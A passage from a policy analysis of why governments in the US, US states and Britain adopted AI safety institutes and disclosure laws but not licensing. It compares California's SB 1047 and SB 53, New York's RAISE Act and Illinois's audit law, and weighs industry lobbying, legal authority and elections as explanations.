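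A developer would probably fear losing sales during a licence review more than the fees and paperwork. Suppose a new model will earn $1.2 billion in the six months before a rival overtakes it. If the review takes one of those months and the rival does not have to wait, the developer loses about $200 million in sales, more than ten times the highest fee estimated above. Much of that loss disappears if the rival has to wait too, so the cost of a licence depends heavily on whether competitors also need one.

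Voluntary testing and reporting rules avoid this problem because neither makes a company delay a release. Compliance cost therefore explains better than public money why developers accepted these measures and resisted the others. This does not establish whether their resistance decided what governments did.

### What a president or minister can do without a new law

A US president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but cannot give them new powers. NIST had long written standards and tested technology, so the Biden administration could place a safety institute inside it without a statute. A later administration can change an arrangement like this just as easily. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

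The Institute for Law & AI surveyed the existing powers in a memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that they could support parts of a tracking and licensing system, but not a full one. The most promising power was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Gladstone had also pointed to.

Executive Order 14110 shows how far that law reaches. The order did not specify which section of the act its reporting duty relied on, but the memorandum identifies section 705, which lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used this section to survey industries that supply the armed forces, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The department said on social media that by late January 2024 it was requiring reports from AI companies.

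In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to run a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then send the company questions. Failing to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. Prison would be a serious penalty, even though the fine is trivial compared with a training budget. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

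Critics said the act was meant to support production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI thought these arguments legally dubious, but agreed that an indefinite reporting duty was unusual in peacetime and that it raised concerns about executive overreach. Even if the duty was lawful, section 705 only lets officials collect information. They cannot use it to block a training run, so it could support a reporting rule but not a licence.

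Title I of the act goes further. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so in theory officials could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions, which would be a partial licence. The memorandum calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and the Biden administration did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 708 is gentler and protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved, which could include agreed limits on the pace of training.

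In Britain, too, ministers can create a research body inside their own department and fund it from money that Parliament has voted, which is how they founded the AI Safety Institute. But making it an offence to release a model without permission would require an act of Parliament that either creates the offence or lets ministers create it. Existing laws allow ministers to block some takeovers of AI companies on security grounds and to control some exports, but neither power lets them set up a general licensing system for training or releasing models at home.

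The legal position is therefore similar in the two countries, but changing it is politically harder in the United States. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its own bills. An American bill needs to pass committees and both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then get the president's signature. Opponents can block it at any of these points or delay it until the session of Congress ends. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

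### Wilson's four kinds of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict how politically difficult a policy will be. He asked who expects to lose from it, who expects to gain, and whether each group is small or large. A few companies that each stand to lose a great deal have good reason to hire lobbyists, but if millions of people each stand to gain a little, few of them will write a letter in support.

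| | Few people pay | Many people pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Few people benefit** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries get their way quietly |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy usually fails unless someone rouses the public | Majoritarian politics: the policy passes if most people think it worthwhile |

The AI measures fit roughly as follows.

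| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Kind of politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety institute | Taxpayers, a little each | The public, and developers that get free expert testing | Majoritarian, with some client politics |
| Voluntary testing | Taxpayers, and developers that agree to it | The same | Majoritarian, with some client politics |
| Reporting duties and published safety frameworks | A few developers, modestly | The public | Entrepreneurial, with weaker opposition |
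| Licensing and compute caps | A few developers, heavily | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Liability | A few developers | Future victims, who do not know who they are, and their lawyers | Mostly entrepreneurial |
| Limits on publishing weights | Developers and users of open models | The public, and rival developers of closed models | Between entrepreneurial and interest-group |
| Whistleblower protection | A few developers, slightly | Their employees and the public | Between entrepreneurial and interest-group |

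Wilson's scheme predicts that institutes and voluntary testing will come easily and reporting duties with some effort. Licences and caps should fail unless a scandal, a disaster or a determined politician overcomes the organised opposition. Wilson had in mind laws such as the American car safety rules of the 1960s, which followed a public campaign by Ralph Nader. The order of events fits this fairly well. California's SB 53 also fits, because entrepreneurial politics can succeed and the bill had a persistent sponsor in State Senator Scott Wiener.

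Licensing is hard to classify in Wilson's scheme, however. If a licence would mostly protect established companies from smaller rivals, as critics of OpenAI's 2023 proposal feared, a few incumbents would benefit while customers and would-be competitors bore the cost. That is client politics, and under Wilson's scheme licensing should then pass quietly. OpenAI's change of position suggests that its managers came to expect more cost than protection from a licence, but they may also have changed their minds about the merits. Classifying licensing only after seeing it fail would not test the scheme.

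### Where cost fails as an explanation

If the need for a statute had been the main obstacle, the executive would presumably have gone as far as existing law allowed. Gladstone had urged it to impose interim safeguards on developers without waiting for Congress, but no administration imposed safeguards of that kind. The reporting duty predated Gladstone's plan, and it required companies to describe their protections but not to adopt any particular ones.

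Legal doubt is part of the answer, because a court might have struck down safeguards required under the Defense Production Act. But the Institute for Law & AI also listed conditions on federal funding among the more promising powers. Agencies could have tried requiring safeguards only from the developers they funded, which would have been narrower and legally safer than imposing them on the whole industry. They did not, which suggests they were somewhat unwilling as well as unable to act, though this is weak evidence without a record of what officials considered.

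The Biden administration did adopt an expensive measure when its legal authority was clear. Its export rule of January 2025 was demanding for companies and risked a quarrel with allies. Neither public spending nor compliance costs would lead one to expect such a rule, but legal authority would, because Congress had long since given the president power over exports. The Trump administration also used export controls when it restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. In both cases, existing law seems to have shaped which measure officials chose, while something else made them willing to act.

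State laws allow a closer test, because several legislatures considered similar measures at about the same time. Whistleblower protection takes almost no public money and costs a law-abiding developer very little. California included it in SB 53, but New York dropped it from the RAISE Act while keeping duties that look more burdensome. A legislature that simply kept the cheapest provisions would not have done this. New York requires developers to register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The penalty for each repeat violation in New York can reach $3 million, three times California's maximum.

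Legislators may have omitted the clause because New York's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. The case shows that even an inexpensive measure may not be adopted, but it is not evidence that anyone fought the clause because of its cost.

Cost alone cannot explain why California, New York and Illinois made different decisions about compulsory outside evaluation, which requires developers to pay independent experts to examine their models. The expense is about the same in each state and falls on the same companies. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York's removed one from RAISE, as CSIS found. Illinois approved a bill that includes it.

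Britain is the strongest evidence against the idea that statutes were simply too difficult to pass. Its institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026, although its ministers faced fewer obstacles in Parliament than an American president faces in Congress. A British bill does use up parliamentary time and may annoy companies that the government hopes to attract, but a government that wanted licensing enough could have accepted both drawbacks.

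### How to measure "cheap"

The argument that governments adopted the least difficult measures can easily become circular. If the proof that institutes were politically easy to adopt is that governments adopted them quickly, then any measure that passes counts as easy and any that fails counts as hard, so no evidence could count against the argument. The risk is greatest when the difficulty is political, because a bill's failure is often the only visible sign that it was hard to pass.

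To avoid circular reasoning, an analyst has to assess a policy's cost and political difficulty before the decision. Public spending is the easiest to measure because budget requests come out months before Congress votes. Officials can estimate compliance costs while a rule is still a draft. To gauge political difficulty, the analyst could count the votes a policy needs, the money its opponents have already spent, and the legislators who have committed to opposing it.

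According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, California's economists expected the state's proposed privacy rules to cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year. The state's privacy agency adopted a narrower version in 2025, so the high estimate may have changed the rules, but it did not prevent their adoption. No comparable estimate exists for a federal licence. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee approves it, and the licensing framework that Hawley and Blumenthal published in 2023 never became a bill.

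## How much did industry opposition weaken binding rules?

Legislators in California and New York passed bills forbidding developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Technology companies and trade groups opposed both bills, and the governors kept both bans out of law. With support from OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois later enacted compulsory outside audits, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Industry opposition therefore explains much of why state laws are mild. It explains less about the absence of licensing, because none of these bills would have required developers to wait for an official's permission.

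State bills are useful evidence because their obligations change from one version to the next, while the kind of model and most of the companies covered stay the same. An analyst can see when legislators removed each duty and who had objected to it.

### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its successor.

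| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million in computing power, and some costly fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
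| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Compute providers | Must identify large customers, keep records and be able to cut them off | No duties |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only |
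| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Changes to the scope | A state agency, with approval from a new board | The legislature, on advice from a state department |

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model, setting out how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would then have decided whether the remaining risk was unreasonable without needing an official's approval, so the bill did not create a licence.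 But the attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to stop the release, and the court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

SB 53 has no equivalent. If a developer's own safety framework permits the release of a dangerous model, the law does not forbid it.

The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most when someone gets hurt. If a developer had spent $200 million on computing power for a model and then broken SB 1047 in a way that killed someone, the state could have sought up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, in addition to damages. SB 53 is arguably stricter about paperwork. SB 1047 allowed penalties based on computing costs only for violations that caused harm, involved theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish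 a required document even if nothing else goes wrong.

Both bills covered very few models. As of May 2026, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's public estimates, all from xAI or OpenAI. So the change in scope mattered less than the changes in what developers had to do.

### The fight over SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* listed three campaign groups as sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and recorded support from labour organisations and some technology companies. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international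 scientific report, campaigned for it.

Legislators weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive incident reports and widened the crime of perjury, but the final version dropped both provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed adding independent audits from 2028, and the version that passed moved the date up to 2026. So legislators were willing to add a demanding new duty while trade groups were already fighting the bill.

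Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. Senator Wiener's office replied that, after the veto, companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

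SB 53 helps show how much Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 mattered, because he signed it even though it shares both features he had criticised. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and takes no account of what people use a model for. Its preamble, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The two bills differed in how much they required of developers.

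This makes it unlikely that the threshold alone led Newsom to veto SB 1047. His stated reasons may still have been sincere, because a crude threshold does less harm in a law that only requires disclosure than in one that can ban a model's release.

### What the governor's experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The report came out in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how legislators used it.

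The experts wanted developers to disclose their risks and safeguards, and cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. They emphasised independent evaluation and favoured compulsory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. They suggested that whistleblower protection could cover dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. They advised against relying on any single threshold to decide what the rules cover. They also cautioned against choosing developers by general measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model.

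The committee's staff drew on recommendations from a report by independent experts, none of which involved a shutdown capability or a ban on release. Legislators who left those out of SB 53 could therefore say they were following the experts. The report did not support their decisions to limit the heavier duties to companies with large revenues or to drop audits. The staff described audits as in line with the report's emphasis on independent evaluation.

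People with no obvious wish to please developers have also defended a law based on disclosure. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma: early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but delay may leave society exposed. SB 53 responds by requiring companies to produce evidence that later laws can draw on. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. These are good arguments against detailed technical mandates but weaker ones against audits, since evidence from companies is more useful if someone checks it.

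### The cuts to SB 53

The most direct evidence of industry influence comes from the committee's staff, who wrote in September 2025 that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, legislators had:

- dropped the independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
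- taken away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors unprotected
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm.

San Francisco Public Press gave the same explanation, reporting that Wiener softened the bill after industry lobbyists complained of too many constraints.

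Legislators don't seem to have needed these cuts to win votes. The committee had passed the bill 10–0 before making them, and an earlier version had passed the Senate 37–0. But legislators could not count on Newsom's agreement, and the cuts probably helped secure his signature, either by meeting his concerns or by reducing the number of companies asking him for another veto. This is an inference from the votes, but it would explain why the bill kept getting weaker despite having almost no opponents in the legislature.

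The trade groups won only some of the changes they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted a more flexible reporting deadline than 15 days and objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. The law kept both the deadline and the whistleblower rules.

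The industry had no single position on which developers the law should cover. The trade groups also lost on the revenue threshold, even though the governor's experts agreed with them. They argued that a law about catastrophic risk should depend on the model, not on the size of its developer. Legislators raised the threshold, which spared more small companies but moved the law further from what the trade groups said they wanted.

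### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025).

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that trade groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul after lobbying the legislature without success. New York gives a governor unusual room to bargain. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that she can agree to sign a bill in return for "chapter amendments", changes that legislators promise to pass afterwards. Opponents therefore had a second chance to change the text after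 losing the main vote.

The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill had no clear rationale and that nobody had shown an urgent need for it, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from the American Innovators Network, argued that sweeping rules impose crushing costs on start-ups and entrench the largest companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so that argument fits it poorly, though a start-up hoping to grow to that size might still have worried.

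Hochul began negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some provisions, including a new state office with wider authority than California's and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when a developer has reason to believe an incident happened.

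The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the sponsors lost both the ban on release and the test based on spending. The bill as passed would have applied in full to a start-up that had raised billions from investors, spent $300 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP and earned $50 million a year. Under the version Hochul agreed to, that start-up would have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

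New York is in some ways better evidence than California, because the legislature had passed its preferred text only six months before Governor Hochul signed a different one. But California had enacted SB 53 in the meantime, and by copying it Hochul could reduce conflicting rules for developers working nationwide. CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect". If uniformity was her main reason, companies still benefited from lobbying, but partly from their earlier lobbying in California.

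Legislators had already removed the whistleblower clause before Hochul began her negotiations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* contained a section on employee protections when its sponsors introduced it, but the text the Senate passed in June did not.

### Why Illinois kept audits

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

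One difference from SB 1047 was that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Trade groups still criticised the Illinois bill's effects on liability and open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, but their criticism did not stop it from passing.

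The Illinois audit was also easier to accept than the one in SB 1047. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with a law built largely around the developer's own safety framework. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which might have required challenging the developer's judgement about how much risk was acceptable.

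Illinois will require audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), while California dropped audits that would have begun in 2030. A late start therefore does not explain why Illinois adopted audits and California did not. Cost does not explain it either, because it would have been much the same in both states.

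The governors' circumstances may have mattered more. Newsom noted early in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so Illinois had far fewer to lose. Pritzker had announced that he would sign the bill, so opponents had little reason to hope for a rewrite. Illinois also voted only weeks after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. That episode had made officials in Washington more receptive to oversight.

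Several things differed, and the evidence comes from only one state, so nobody can say which difference was decisive. The companies' support, the most obvious explanation, may have come partly from their expecting the bill to pass. A company in that position can gain more by endorsing the bill and influencing its details than by opposing it and losing.

### Money, jobs and expertise

The largest reported sum is more than $100 million for Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). According to San Francisco Public Press, the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other business leaders. The group campaigned for three months to change the RAISE Act, donated towards Hochul's 2026 re-election and publicly attacked one of the bill's authors.

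Spending on individual bills was much smaller. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, spent more than $300,000. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The $100 million was for elections across the country, so it was not the cost of changing one state's law. It may also have discouraged legislators elsewhere. Bores was running for Congress when the campaign against him began, and a politician who saw it might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Comparing successive drafts of a bill can't detect that kind of influence, so it will tend to understate the effect of money.

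The American Prospect judged that Hochul ended up siding with the technology companies, but it also reported that backers of the RAISE Act held a fundraiser for her. Accepting money from one side is therefore not enough to explain her decision.

Political scientists distinguish lobbying and donations from the structural power of business. A governor who depends on companies for jobs and tax revenue may protect them without being asked. Newsom's remark about California's 32 companies fits this description. If structural power was the main cause of the veto, SB 1047 might have failed even without opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

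Companies also influence laws by supplying expertise, as the few frontier developers did for both American and European rules. Anthropic published its own proposed transparency law while the states were debating theirs. SB 53 has the same core requirements, that developers publish a safety framework and assess and reduce risks. But legislators did not simply copy the proposal, since SB 53 also covers security for model weights, which Anthropic had left out.

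Experts also move between the institutions involved. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's group, has since joined Anthropic, and one of Ziosi's co-authors now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves show how few specialists there are, but they are weak evidence that a future employer influenced anyone's advice.

### Supporters and opponents who do not fit

OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023, so companies have not always opposed binding rules. Congress did not act on this opportunity even though the best-known developer was in favour, so that developer's opposition cannot explain the failure. Other companies may have been less keen, and OpenAI later changed its mind.

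Commercial interest more easily explains Anthropic's support for SB 53 than its cautious support for SB 1047, which would have exposed the company to damages and outside audits. Anthropic's letter to the committee said that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, and that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that already pays for such practices gains when its rivals have to pay for them too. This does not make the argument wrong, and the same reasoning applies to any rule that prevents a race to the bottom.

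Some opponents had reasons other than profit. The AI Alliance, whose members include universities, lobbied against both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. SB 1047 posed a real problem for people who publish or study open models, because it would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified copies as well as from the model itself. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a cautious lawyer might have advised a developer never to publish weights at all. University researchers would then have lost access to the most capable open models.

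The bill's drafters tried to address this concern. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, and the new board would have included someone from the open-source community. But developers would still have had a duty of care over modified copies. The trade-off between safety and open research would have existed even if no company had stood to lose money.

### Which changes would have happened anyway?

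Researchers often estimate a lobby's influence by comparing what it asked for with what it got. This method overstates influence when legislators had other reasons to make the same change. For each main change, the table lists the evidence that industry asked for it and any evidence that legislators had other reasons to make it.

| Change | Evidence that opposition mattered | Evidence of other causes |
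| --- | --- | --- |
| No shutdown capability or duties on compute providers | Companies fought SB 1047, and the shutdown rule was among its most controversial provisions | European legislators never considered either idea |
| No ban on release | Two legislatures passed bans, and both governors stopped them after lobbying | Newsom's experts emphasised disclosure, and Hochul could copy California |
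| No audits in SB 53 | Staff attributed the cut to opposition | Few, since the experts favoured independent evaluation |
| Lower penalties | Staff attributed California's cut to opposition | New York moved towards California's figures |
| Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue | Staff attributed the increase to opposition | Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, and some trade groups objected to the test |
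| No whistleblower clause in New York | Little | Existing labour law already covered some of the same reports |

SB 1047's shutdown and compute-provider duties would probably have been dropped even without much lobbying. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Companies also lobbied the European Union over its AI Act, but proposals for such duties never got far enough there that companies had to defeat them.

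Industry opposition was most likely the decisive reason SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Legislators had added audits to the bill, the governor's experts supported independent checks, and the staff gave opposition as the reason for the cut. Illinois soon showed that a state could enact such a requirement. The effect of opposition on the proposed release bans is less certain. One of them might well have become law without organised opposition, but Newsom had his own doubts about SB 1047, and regulators still lacked reliable tests for deciding which risks were unreasonable.

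There are no successive drafts of a licensing bill to compare. A developer that fought a ban it would mostly have been left to apply to itself had even more reason to fight an agency that could refuse permission, and legislators could foresee this. Expected opposition may therefore have kept them from writing licensing bills at all, but doubts about whether licensing would work may have done the same. The history of these state bills is not enough to separate the two explanations.

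## Did elections and changes of government decide the outcome?

Elections decided some outcomes, but they do not explain why licensing failed. Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 ended the federal requirement to report large training runs. But when power changed hands in the United States, Britain and Canada, none of them was on course to pass a licensing law for frontier models. Australia dropped its proposed rules even though voters had re-elected the same party and prime minister. In Britain, Labour won power promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had still not introduced a bill to create them.

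### What the 2024 election ended in Washington

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Companies no longer had to report their largest training runs, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made the reporting requirement permanent.

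The election probably decided the fate of the reporting duty, which was already in force. Trump's party had said before the election that it would repeal the order that imposed the duty. His opponent, Kamala Harris, had announced the US AI Safety Institute herself and would have had little reason to abandon the order behind it.

Licensing had made much less progress. Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans controlled the House. The licensing framework that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published in 2023 never became a bill. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research, but they only asked committees to work out when compulsory testing before release would be justified.

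Even milder bills stalled. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in that Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In September 2026 they were still working on its successor. Trump's election made a licensing law less likely, but Congress had not been close to passing one before then.

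The institute survived, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, adding "Super Intelligence" to the title.

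### The attempts to override state laws

The United States has no federal rules for frontier models, so the main binding rules are state laws such as California's SB 53. Republicans in Congress tried to use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, to stop states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years without setting federal safety rules in its place.

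Republicans also controlled the Senate, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so party control cannot explain the result. Many Republicans wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or objected to the federal government overruling their governors.

After Congress also left preemption out of that year's defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois enacted its audit law the following July.

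In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave alone those on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million a day.

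Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. A maximum would matter most if the technology changes quickly, because the draft would stop states for three years from responding to a danger in how companies develop models. The draft still offered safety campaigners far more than the 2025 moratorium, which would have given them nothing.

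### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, a change of government should have made binding rules more likely. The Conservatives had said in February 2024 that such rules would probably become necessary but that it was too early to write them. Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a majority of more than 150 seats, and *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme.

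In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would come within a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. But in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the legislation by at least another year.

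Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The American election may explain the new name, but no British election does, since Labour had by then been in office for seven months. The change also made sense domestically, because the institute had tested for cyber and biological dangers from the start.

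Labour changed its leader in 2026, and Andy Burnham became prime minister. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has varied in how willing he sounds to legislate. In a letter to a committee of MPs in September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Soon afterwards, he told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In a speech on 12 October, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

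Narayan argued at the conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime. Copyright law also does little to stop a company from training a model abroad and selling it in Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

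The government did add some AI powers to other legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used those powers when Rough wrote in October. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. The following month, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI incidents and loss of control.

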